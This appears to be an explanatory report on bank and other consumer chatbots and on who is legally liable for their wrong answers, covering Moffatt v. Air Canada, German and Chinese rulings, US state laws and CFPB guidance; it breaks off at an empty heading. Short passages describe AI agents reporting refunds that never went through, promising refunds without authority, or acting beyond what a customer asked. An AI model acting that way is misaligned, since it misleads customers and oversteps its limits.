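# Chatbots in Regulated Financial Customer Service and Who Answers for Their Mistakes

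## How financial firms use chatbots

A chatbot is software that converses with customers for a company, by text or voice. Banks, lenders, insurers and payment companies use chatbots in their apps, on their websites and on their phone lines to answer questions that branch or call-centre staff would once have handled. Some chatbots can also lock a card, pay a bill or move money. Financial regulators already oversaw these companies before they adopted chatbots. Here, "firm" means a regulated company of this kind, and "supplier" means a business that sells a firm its chatbot or the AI model behind it.

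*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal regulator for consumer finance, traces customer service from branches to call centres, phone menus, live chat with staff and then chatbots. Capital One launched Eno, which works by text message, in 2017, and Bank of America launched Erica a year later. By 2023 each of the ten largest US commercial banks had a chatbot. Many relied on suppliers. Kasisto provided chatbots for JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, and Wells Fargo built its assistant on Google's cloud platform. Erica had handled over 1 billion interactions by October 2022 and passed 3 billion in August 2025, according to WTOP's *Bank Chatbots are 'Fast but Stupid'* (2025).

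### Three kinds of system

The oldest chatbots follow a script. The customer picks from a menu or types a sentence, and the software uses a decision tree or keywords to select a reply that somebody at the firm wrote in advance. The simplest are little more than a list of frequently asked questions in a chat window.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, and it composes its answers instead of picking them from a list. A firm that uses one for customer service usually adds retrieval, in which other software first searches the firm's own documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. The answer should then reflect the firm's actual terms rather than what the model learned in training.

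An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as reading an account, filing a dispute or moving money. Definitions vary. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU body that sets common standards for bank supervision, defines agentic AI in its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) as systems that use language models and act with a high level of autonomy, within certain rules. Some surveys also include software that only advises staff.

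Chatbots could act on customers' accounts before AI agents existed. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, which launched in 2020 and which the CFPB classes as rule-based, can transfer money between accounts and dispute transactions, but only by following paths that a programmer laid out. With an AI agent, the model decides from the conversation which actions to take and in what order, so it may follow a path that nobody at the firm foresaw.

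Suppose a customer's bill payment leaves her account on Friday, her wages arrive on Saturday, and the bank covers the gap and charges her a $35 overdraft fee. She sees only the $35 charge, so she opens the chat window and types, "Why was I charged this fee?"

When a customer asks about a fee she doesn't recognize, a scripted chatbot matches the word "fee" and offers a link to the price list or a menu of overdraft, card and transfer fees, but she doesn't know which kind she was charged. If she types "what's this $35 for?", the script might find no keyword and ask her to rephrase. Better scripts can show recent transactions, where she might see a line labelled "overdraft fee", but they don't explain how the overdraft happened. Because a scripted chatbot can only give replies that somebody wrote and could check, its errors are mostly outdated text or the wrong text for the question. It can also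 leave customers in what the CFPB calls a "doom loop", where it keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person.

A language model with retrieval does better on the wording. Software searches the bank's documents for passages close in meaning to her question, finds the fee schedule and a clause of the account terms, and passes both to the model along with her question. The model then writes a clear paragraph about overdraft fees. However, the search may return last year's schedule or the terms of an account she doesn't have, and the model may drop a condition from the clause or add one that isn't there. The system also uses the bank's documents but not her account records, so it can explain what an overdraft fee is but can't determine whether she was charged one. If it replies "your balance fell below zero on Friday", that is a guess, even if correct, and she has no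 way to tell.

An AI agent can open the transaction list, find the fee, see that the payment and the wages were a day apart, and explain the charge correctly. If the bank allows it, the agent may then refund the fee. It can still pick the wrong charge when there are two on one day, promise a refund it has no authority to give, or report a refund that never went through. It may also do something she didn't ask for, such as opening a formal dispute when she only wanted to understand her statement. A wrong action by an agent changes the account itself, while a wrong answer from the first two systems leaves her with a false belief that she may act on.

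Whichever system the customer is using, her next message might be "I never agreed to this and I want it back". That may be a complaint, meaning an expression of dissatisfaction that a regulator's rules require the firm to record, investigate and answer. The firm's duties would then change, even if the chat window looked the same.

### Why firms deploy them

Nonninger (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, an analysis for the research company Javelin Strategy, writes that chatbots appeal to banks because they offer convenient, fast service that scales easily and costs less than older channels. Firms also use them to serve customers at night, when a call centre may be closed.

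How much money chatbots save is harder to establish. The CFPB cites an estimate of $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per customer interaction. That estimate comes from a 2017 forecast for 2022 by Juniper Research, a market research company, so it doesn't measure actual savings.

The CFPB also gives less flattering reasons for using chatbots. Customers learn how good a firm's service is only after they have joined, and borrowers can't choose which company services their mortgage, so a firm may save on service without losing much business. The bureau adds that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive fees, and that some firms may intend this. The evidence for that last point is thin because the source is a news investigation of rent-setting software, not of a bank.

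Customers mostly use chatbots for small matters. The consulting firm Deloitte (2025) surveyed 2,027 US bank customers in January 2025 and found that they used chatbots mainly for technical support (60%) and questions about existing accounts (53%). Fewer had used one to apply for a loan or get personal advice. Those who preferred chatbots to staff gave quick responses, which firms also want, as the main reason (78%).

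### How many firms and customers use them

Most financial firms now have some AI in customer support, but figures for how many let it talk to customers unaided are much lower. In a global survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 74% of firms were at least piloting AI-powered customer support (82% of financial technology companies and 67% of established institutions). A pilot may reach very few customers, and "support" can include tools that only staff see.

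The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. Among the most common uses are fraud alerts, help for call-centre operators, voicebots and automated answers to common questions. Because the first two do not require customers to talk to a language model, the share of surveyed banks whose customers do so is at most 55%.

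The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, received responses from 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents of some kind, mostly for office productivity and coding, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 16%, or about 17 firms, used agents to communicate automatically with customers, and the share is 34% if planned deployments are included. No more than 9% expected that within a year they would let agents take actions such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

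The same survey shows that firms limit what their agents can do on their own. About 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. An agent that could refund the customer's $35 fee without a person's help would therefore be rare in the UK in late 2026. The regulators caution that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

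The most often quoted estimate of how many customers use bank chatbots dates from 2022. The CFPB reported that over 98 million people in the US, or 37% of the population, used them that year, and cited a projection of 110.9 million by 2026. Both numbers came from a market research article published in December 2022. However, 98 million is 37% of about 265 million people, which is close to the number of US adults and well below the total population.

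JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) reports, from a survey of 18,028 US bank and credit card customers between January and March 2026, that 28% of those who use national bank and card apps use the virtual assistant. In Deloitte's survey a year earlier, 37% had never interacted with a banking chatbot, so 63% had. The two results are compatible because many people have tried a chatbot once, perhaps on a website, but do not use the one in their app.

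JD Power also found that users of virtual assistants were more satisfied with their apps than non-users, by 18 points on a 1,000-point scale. This is weak evidence that the assistants please people, because their users already tend to be younger, more comfortable with technology and heavier users of the app. The differences among tasks are more informative. Satisfaction with the assistants dropped sharply when customers tried to resolve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud, where mistakes do the most harm.

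Most customers would still rather talk to a person. Deloitte found that 74% preferred human staff to chatbots even for simple, routine queries. In TD Bank's 2026 survey of over 2,500 consumers, 81% wanted some human involvement when phoning the bank for support, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. The 81% consists of 42% of respondents who would let AI gather the information before passing them to a person, and 39% who wanted to speak immediately to a person using AI tools.

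Survey answers about AI agents vary with the question asked. In the TD survey, 48% were open to AI assistants that help with everyday tasks such as paying bills and transferring funds. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of almost 2,600 US bank customers, 83% said they would feel anxious about an AI agent acting on their finances without their approval, and 66% thought the risk of errors outweighed the benefits. The words "without their approval" probably account for much of the gap, because an agent that proposes a refund and waits for the customer to agree is different from one that makes the refund on its own.

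Two other findings from these surveys do not measure trust in a bank's own chatbot. The Deloitte survey found that 49% trust generative AI tools for information on banking products, against 79% for banks' own websites, but the 49% concerns tools from outside AI companies. The TD survey found that the share of consumers using AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, as CX Dive (2026) reported, but those figures cover AI tools in general. Consumers may well trust a bank's own chatbot more because they trust the bank's website.

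### What the rules apply to

Financial rules mostly govern what a firm does to its customers, whatever tool it uses. If the law requires a lender to state a fee correctly, the duty is the same whether the statement comes from a letter, a clerk or a chatbot. The CFPB says chatbots must comply with US federal consumer financial laws, just as the processes they replace had to, and a firm may be liable when they don't. There are exceptions, such as duties to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and regulators have begun to address the newer tools by name. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as firms. But a firm that wants to know its duties should start with the existing rules on fees, disputes and complaints.

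Four terms recur in those rules. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for firms, supervise them and penalise those that break the rules. A conduct rule governs how a firm must treat its customers, rather than, say, how much capital it must hold. An ombudsman is an independent body that settles individual disputes between customers and firms out of court, normally at no charge to the customer. Redress is whatever a firm must do to put things right for a customer it has wronged, such as refunding a fee, paying compensation or correcting a record.

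Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the customer that the $35 was a one-off, she changes nothing, and the next month the bank takes another $35. An ombudsman would decide whether she should get redress. A regulator would more likely ask whether the bank's explanations of fees break a conduct rule across all its customers. A chatbot with a mistake about fees in its documents can repeat it to everyone who asks, while a clerk who has misunderstood the fee schedule misleads only the customers that clerk serves.

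## Who is liable when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information

A company is usually liable for wrong information given by a chatbot on its website. A Canadian tribunal and a German court both held companies liable, on different legal grounds, while a Chinese court ruled the other way in a case about a different kind of chatbot. The Canadian decision, the best known of the three, concerned two airline tickets and less than $900.

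### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after the trip. Moffatt never read that page, according to the law firm Lerners.

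Moffatt paid CA$794.98 to fly out the next day and CA$845.38 to fly home a few days later. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that a bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee and Moffatt discussed claiming it after travel. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot.

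Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, and asked for $880, the difference between the fares paid and two fares of $380. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on the documents on 14 February 2024 and awarded $650.88. He took the $380 to exclude taxes and airport charges, which Moffatt would have paid on a cheaper ticket too. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The tribunal's own figures actually give damages of $670.88. The decision contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour.)

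### What Moffatt had to prove

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, in which someone loses money by reasonably relying on a wrong statement made without reasonable care. This is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation whether or not the two sides have a contract. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". Rivers applied it to the claim and listed five elements that Moffatt had to show were more likely than not true.

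A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care towards a particular person. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. A bank has the same relationship with its account holders, which is the main reason the decision matters outside aviation. Like Moffatt, bank customers constantly ask whether a certain charge applies and whether they can get some of it back later. Courts had applied similar reasoning to a financial firm long before chatbots. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced.

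The chatbot's reply was an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. It contradicted the linked page, and the airline had already admitted that it was misleading.

The negligence standard required the company to take reasonable care to make sure that what it told customers was accurate. Rivers found that Air Canada had not met this standard, but explained little of his reasoning. The airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had checked it. Sookman calls this gap unfortunate and thinks Air Canada could have tried to show how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the reply was wrong but not careless. Lerners also thinks Rivers reached the finding easily because the airline did not provide this information.

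Sookman, citing a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, adds that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, a person wrote the sentence about the 90 days and nobody checked it against the policy page, which would be hard to defend as careful. A bank using a language model is in a different position, because the model may get a figure wrong in one conversation out of several thousand even if the bank's documents are correct. The bank could then present its test results and error rates to argue that it took reasonable care. Moffatt gives no guidance on how a tribunal should weigh that evidence, and *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports no comparable US decision as of June 2026.

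Rivers accepted that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer has no way to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

Rivers found that relying on the chatbot's reply caused Moffatt's loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and Rivers believed this because Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and pursued it afterwards. His calculation of the loss is less convincing. Damages in tort aim to put the person where they would have been if nobody had made the wrong statement. On Moffatt's own evidence, that meant not taking the flights, but Rivers awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, which is what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot's reply had been true. This mattered little with a few hundred dollars at stake, but with a mortgage the two sums can be far apart.

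### The airline's defences

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the company's website, and the company responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

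Nobody outside Air Canada knows where its argument came from. The law academic Barry Allan suggested a possible source the following week, in a mailing list thread to which Daly also contributed (Daly 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Allan wrote that courts in England, and perhaps Canada, have held that Google is not liable for defamatory search results that appear without human intervention, and that the airline may have had those cases in mind. If so, the comparison is weak, because a search engine shows what other people have written, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy.

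The airline also argued that the correct information was one click away, on its "Bereavement travel" page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. This part of the decision matters most to banks, because nearly every bank publishes its fees and terms on its site. Under this reasoning, publishing the correct fees would not excuse a bank whose chatbot misstated them.

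Air Canada's last defence relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage. The airline described what the tariff said but did not submit the relevant part as evidence. Rivers wrote that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better, and held that Air Canada had not proved any contractual defence. He therefore did not decide whether such a defence could work.

### How far the decision reaches

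The tribunal that decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* hears claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions bind no court. The American publication Business Law Today calls the case a helpful reminder but notes that it "is not a court decision". Hedley (2024) called the case "low-level" and the problem "only rather superficially analyzed" in the message that opened the mailing-list thread, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. An employee represented the airline. Daly doubts that this was carelessness, because the tribunal's general rule is that parties appear without lawyers. The case may therefore have been argued without a legally trained person on either side.

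That is a good reason not to treat the decision as settled law on AI, but a weaker reason for a firm to expect a different result. The core holding, that a company is responsible for what it publishes through its own software, is old and fairly uncontroversial. Kelvin Low, another academic in the same thread, thought it "must be correct" whether the technology is deterministic or, like a language model, partly random. The points still open are negligence, contract terms and warnings, which the airline argued badly or not at all.

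### Later rulings

The closest later case went to a much higher court. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sued Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website said yes when asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. Neither holds any specialist qualification. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct and were misleading, and ordered the company not to repeat them.

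Aesthetify argued its case in far more detail than Air Canada had. It claimed that the chatbot worked autonomously and by statistical probability, so no human had decided on the answers, and that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard. It also argued that an outside contractor had built the system and trained it only on the company's own web texts, which it said were correct. Finally, it argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the site, which it said were also correct.

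The judges rejected all of these arguments. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had easily fixed the problem by instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges concluded from this that the company had enough influence over the chatbot for the answers to count as its own. They compared the chatbot to software that drafts contracts from a customer's inputs, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the company behind it. They also disagreed that the public distrusts chatbots, reasoning that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's and that a company would hardly install a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

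According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would be responsible for its chatbot's false answer even if its contractor had programmed the chatbot with only correct data. This matters a good deal for banks that use retrieval. The judges added that Aesthetify would also have lost under a test of reasonable care, because patients were obviously likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company could have blocked the false answer before launch as easily as it did afterwards. A borrower's question about fees is just as easy to foresee. However, the judges stressed that healthcare calls for especially strict standards, and they left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

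The ruling is an order to stop, with penalties of up to €250,000 for each further breach, and no customer received compensation. It was not final as of June 2026, because the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on what they regarded as new legal questions.

A regional court in Munich took a similar line two weeks later in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as mere search results (LG München I, 2026, headnotes). It granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). It also rejected Google's argument that users should check the summaries themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares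 Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The search-engine defence that Allan had in mind for Air Canada therefore failed even for a search engine, at least when it generated its own text.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A user asked a general-purpose AI app about universities, and the app gave wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the app insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The judgment probably dates from December 2025 or earlier, because the court's announcement of 29 December already described it as in force. Ivy Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, dates it to January 2026, the month Li (2026) reported the case in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*.

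CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives the fullest English account of the ruling. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a promise of its own. The app's promise to pay was not the developer's either, because the app was not its agent or messenger and nothing showed that the developer had set it up to announce an intention to pay. The user could not reasonably treat such output as a commitment. The tort claim required proof of fault, and the court found none because the developer had used the usual technical measures to improve accuracy and had put clear warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen. The user had also suffered no actual loss.

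The Hangzhou ruling offers banks little reassurance. The developer's app answered questions about anything, and the court thought the developer could not check every answer in advance. A bank's chatbot mostly answers questions about the bank's own products, and the bank knows the right answers. The court's finding about messengers seems less applicable when a bank has deliberately connected its fee schedule to the chatbot so that customers can ask about fees. The court also expected more prominent warnings when a professional question affects someone's property. Hangzhou may well be compatible with Moffatt and Hamm, since it concerned a developer's general-purpose tool and they concerned information companies gave about themselves.

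### Would a disclaimer or a better contract term have helped?

Sookman notes that Air Canada does not seem to have relied on any website terms disclaiming liability, although companies often include them for chatbots. A notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" mainly affects whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, since a customer who has read it is less justified in trusting the answer. Such notices helped the developer in the Hangzhou case. In the Hamm case, Aesthetify's similar argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes failed, though it relied on general public knowledge and not on a warning that its patients had seen.

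Liability would probably depend a good deal on the wording and position of the notice. A general warning at the foot of the chat window casts doubt on every answer, including those the firm wants customers to act on, and Rivers's remark about double-checking weakens it. A specific warning is stronger. If the chatbot gives a figure for a charge and adds in the same message that it is an estimate and that the customer should get a written quotation from staff before acting, a customer who goes ahead without the quotation has a much harder case. However, such warnings send more customers to staff, which the firm installed the chatbot to avoid.

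To defend itself with contract terms, Air Canada needed a term that dealt with its wrong description of the refund policy. If it had produced the tariff, and the tariff plainly ruled out refunds after travel, that would have proved the policy but not answered Moffatt's complaint that the airline had described it wrongly. Examples of terms that might have helped are an exclusion of liability for website information and an entire-agreement clause, under which only the written contract counts, not earlier statements. Low wondered whether the airline had such a clause and whether it would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. Courts in the EU and the UK can refuse to apply a term that is unfair to a consumer, and a term that lets a firm misdescribe its own charges without consequence would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

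### Laws that bar the "AI did it" defence

Two US states have passed laws barring the argument that Rivers found remarkable. In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). AB 316 added this section, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and was enacted on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

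The section removes one defence but creates no new liability. A customer in California still has to prove a claim in the ordinary way. The firm may still argue that the error did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that someone else, such as the supplier or the customer, was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A chatbot that only matches keywords to stored replies may fall outside that definition, though it would be implausible for a firm to claim that such a chatbot had acted on its own.

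Utah adopted its rule earlier. From May 2024, the Utah Legislature (2024) provided that it is no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", committed the unlawful act or helped to bring it about. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) re-enacted the rule from 7 May 2025. The current text, in the state code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* chapter (Utah Legislature, 2025), was amended in 2026 but keeps the same three parts.

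Utah's rule stops a firm from blaming the AI even when nobody was harmed, whereas California's section applies only when a plaintiff claims that AI harmed them. But Utah's rule is narrower than California's in that it applies only to the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, not to an ordinary negligence claim like Moffatt's. It also excludes scripted chatbots, because the chapter defines generative AI by its unscripted output. Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI-focused consumer protection bill* points out that the 2024 act gave customers no right to sue under it. The current chapter leaves enforcement to the division and the state's attorney general, but preserves any other remedies customers already have.

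Neither statute would have changed the result in Moffatt or Hamm, where the defence failed without one. In practice, the statutes save customers from having to argue against that defence.

### A worked case: the early-repayment charge

Suppose a borrower owes £150,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage, with a charge of 3%, or £4,500, if she repays before the fixed period ends. She asks her bank's chatbot what it would cost to leave now, and it answers 1%, or £1,500. Switching to another lender would save her £2,800 in interest over the rest of the period, so by the chatbot's figure she would gain £1,300. She switches, the bank charges her £4,500, and she is £1,700 worse off than if she had stayed.

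In tort she has to prove the five elements. She should have little trouble with the duty of care and the wrong figure. On negligence, the bank can show how it tested the chatbot, which Air Canada did not do. She would reply that the size of an early-repayment charge is among the first things any tester should have tried. The main dispute is likely to be over reliance, because the bank can point to the 3% in the agreement she signed. That agreement helps the bank more than the linked page helped Air Canada, because Moffatt had never agreed to the page. But people ask a chatbot because they don't want to search a long mortgage document, and the bank offered the chatbot for that purpose.

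If she wins, her loss is £1,700, because without the wrong answer she would have kept her old mortgage. But if the new lender would have saved her £5,000, moving would have been worthwhile even at the true charge. She would have moved anyway, so the wrong answer would have caused her no loss. A bank would certainly argue this where the figures allowed it, and a law like California's would not prevent it, since that section does not restrict arguments about causation.

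In contract, she claims instead that the bank agreed to charge her 1% and must keep to it. If she won, she would get £3,000, the difference between the two charges, regardless of how much she saved on interest. But she has to show that the bank made a promise. "Your early-repayment charge is 1%" wrongly describes her existing agreement, and a court may well find no offer to change it. "Repay this month and we will charge you only 1%" is much closer to an offer.

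She must also show that the chatbot could commit the bank. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from Syracuse University, analyses this using apparent authority, the rule that a business may have to honour a representative's promise if the business led the customer to believe the representative could make it. In the article's example, a chatbot issued a discount code without permission and a customer used it on a large order. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide. A bank can easily weaken this claim by telling customers in the chat window that the assistant cannot change their agreement. In common-law countries such as England and Canada, she would normally also have to show that she gave the bank something in return, or that she acted on the promise in a way that makes it unfair for the bank to go back on it.

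Consumer-protection law depends least on the bank's state of mind. In Hamm, the association had to show that a misleading statement was made in the course of business and was likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It did not have to prove carelessness or financial loss. The British position on responsibility is similar. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's general consumer-law enforcer, tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it gives a fair idea of how the CMA would treat a wrong charge. For the borrower, the weakness of this route is that often only a public authority or consumer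 association can use it, and it may end in an order to correct the chatbot with no money for her. An ombudsman may be quicker than any of the three routes. Whether the bank can recover its own loss from the supplier does not affect what it owes her.

Whatever legal claim a customer brings, she needs to show what the chatbot told her. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer had a screenshot. A borrower who asked by voice may have no proof unless the bank kept a recording, but a bank that has one and doesn't produce it risks having that held against it. Air Canada offered no evidence of what its bereavement fare would have been, though it was in the best position to know, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline.

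## Which regulators can act in the United States

Several US authorities could act against a financial firm whose chatbot misleads customers, but there is no well-known public case of one doing so because of what a chatbot said. The CFPB has the widest powers over consumer finance and published the main official study of chatbots, but it has cut back its enforcement sharply since early 2025. State attorneys general, bank regulators and FINRA, which regulates brokers, can each act against some firms.

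### The CFPB's 2023 study

The CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance* in June 2023, drawing on a market review and complaints from the public. The bureau wrote that these complaints increasingly described trouble with chatbots. It quoted eight of them, dated between June 2020 and January 2023, but gave no total for chatbot complaints and no error rates.

Several of the eight describe doom loops, in which the software could not handle the problem and the customer found no way to reach a person. One person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have. A credit card customer whose payment was due that day went round in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another person and their mortgage company had spent two weeks trying to reach a member of staff about a credit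 file that the mortgage company could not open, although the chatbot said the file was not frozen.

This is decent evidence that doom loops happen, but weak evidence about the chatbots banks use now. Seven of the eight complaints predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they probably concern scripted systems. The eighth is about a "chat agent" who promised to open a dispute and never did, and who may well have been human. For language models, the bureau relied on tests of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which were not answering from a bank's own documents. Its figure that 80% of consumers left a chatbot interaction more frustrated came from a Forbes article about holiday customer service.

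The bureau sorted the risks into three groups. A firm may break federal consumer law if its chatbot gives inaccurate information, fails to recognize that a customer is invoking a legal right, or leaks personal data. It may lose customers' trust by making staff hard to reach. It may also harm people financially and directly, for example when a wrong answer leads to a fee that contributes to a default.

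The least obvious of these is a chatbot's failure to notice that a customer is exercising a legal right. The bureau warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. The customer who typed "I never agreed to this and I want it back" about her $35 charge did not use the word "dispute", but such a message can oblige a US bank to investigate within a fixed time. Even a chatbot that recognises the dispute may be unable to resolve it if it can only repeat the record that the customer says is wrong.

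The bureau's example of a data failure involved a chatbot supplier, Inbenta. In 2018 hackers put malicious code into a chatbot that Inbenta had provided for Ticketmaster UK's payment page. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 sets of card details.

The bureau wrote in a footnote that the study imposed no obligations and did not interpret any statute or regulation, so a firm can violate the underlying law but not the study itself.

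### The law a chatbot can break

The Consumer Financial Protection Act, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. Each of these three categories has its own legal test.

A statement is deceptive if it misleads, or is likely to mislead, a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decisions. A false assurance that the $35 fee was a one-off, which led the customer to pay it again, would fit this test well. The authority would not have to show that the bank was careless, whereas Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was. In a post accompanying the study, the CFPB wrote that it had repeatedly found that inaccurate information, including answers from customer service staff, could break the ban.

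A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh. This standard fits a doom loop better than deception does, because the chatbot may never have said anything false. The bank would reply that the chatbot answers most people faster and that the customer could have phoned, so whether anyone answered the phone would matter a great deal.

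Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, inability to protect her own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm. The clearest case would be a bank that deliberately built its chatbot to steer people away from refunds, but a regulator would need evidence of how the bank designed the chatbot.

Customers cannot sue under this ban, so it protects them only as far as a public authority chooses to enforce it. This is why the state of the CFPB matters so much.

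Section 1034(c) of the same Act requires banks and credit unions with over $10 billion in assets to comply "in a timely manner" with a customer's request for information about her account. The duty has applied since July 2011, but the CFPB did not explain its interpretation until October 2023, in *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (2023). It listed obstacles that might violate the duty, including very long waits for staff, having to submit the same request several times, and having to deal with a chatbot that "does not understand or adequately respond" to requests, as quoted in Orrick's *CFPB Issues Advisory Opinion on Junk Fees and Customer Requests for Information* (2023). The bureau set no fixed deadline for an answer and acknowledged that chatbots can speed up some answers.

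For chatbots, this duty is in one way stricter than the ban on deception, because a bank can break it just by failing to give a customer the account information she requests, even if it says nothing untrue. But the duty has hardly been tested. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law blog, noted in February 2024 that no enforcement action or examination finding under section 1034(c) had yet appeared.

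### The withdrawals of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The chatbot study, which was research and gave no guidance, is not on the list. The list does include the 2023 opinion on information requests and a 2022 circular on weak data security that the study had cited. The bureau also withdrew its 2022 rule on how states may enforce the Act.

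Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance. The bureau would now issue guidance only where it reduced the burden on firms, it needed less guidance because it was cutting enforcement to what statutes required, and firms had no strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. He added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

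In a footnote to the notice, the CFPB singles out the opinion on information requests for criticism, although the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which writes manuals for lawyers who represent consumers, argues that the notice criticizes no particular document. The CFPB objected to the opinion's view that charging customers for information probably breaks the law, because section 1034(c) does not mention fees. It did not object to the passage on chatbots, which stays closer to the statute. A bank whose chatbot never provides the requested information has not complied with the request, whether or not the CFPB has issued an opinion.

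NCLC's view of the legal effect is better supported. The statutes and regulations have not changed, a court may still find the reasoning in a withdrawn document persuasive, and a later director could restore the documents as quickly as Vought withdrew them. The bureau can sue up to three years after it discovers a violation, so a bank that relaxes its controls now could be sued under a later director if its chatbot misleads customers in 2026.

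### The CFPB in late 2026

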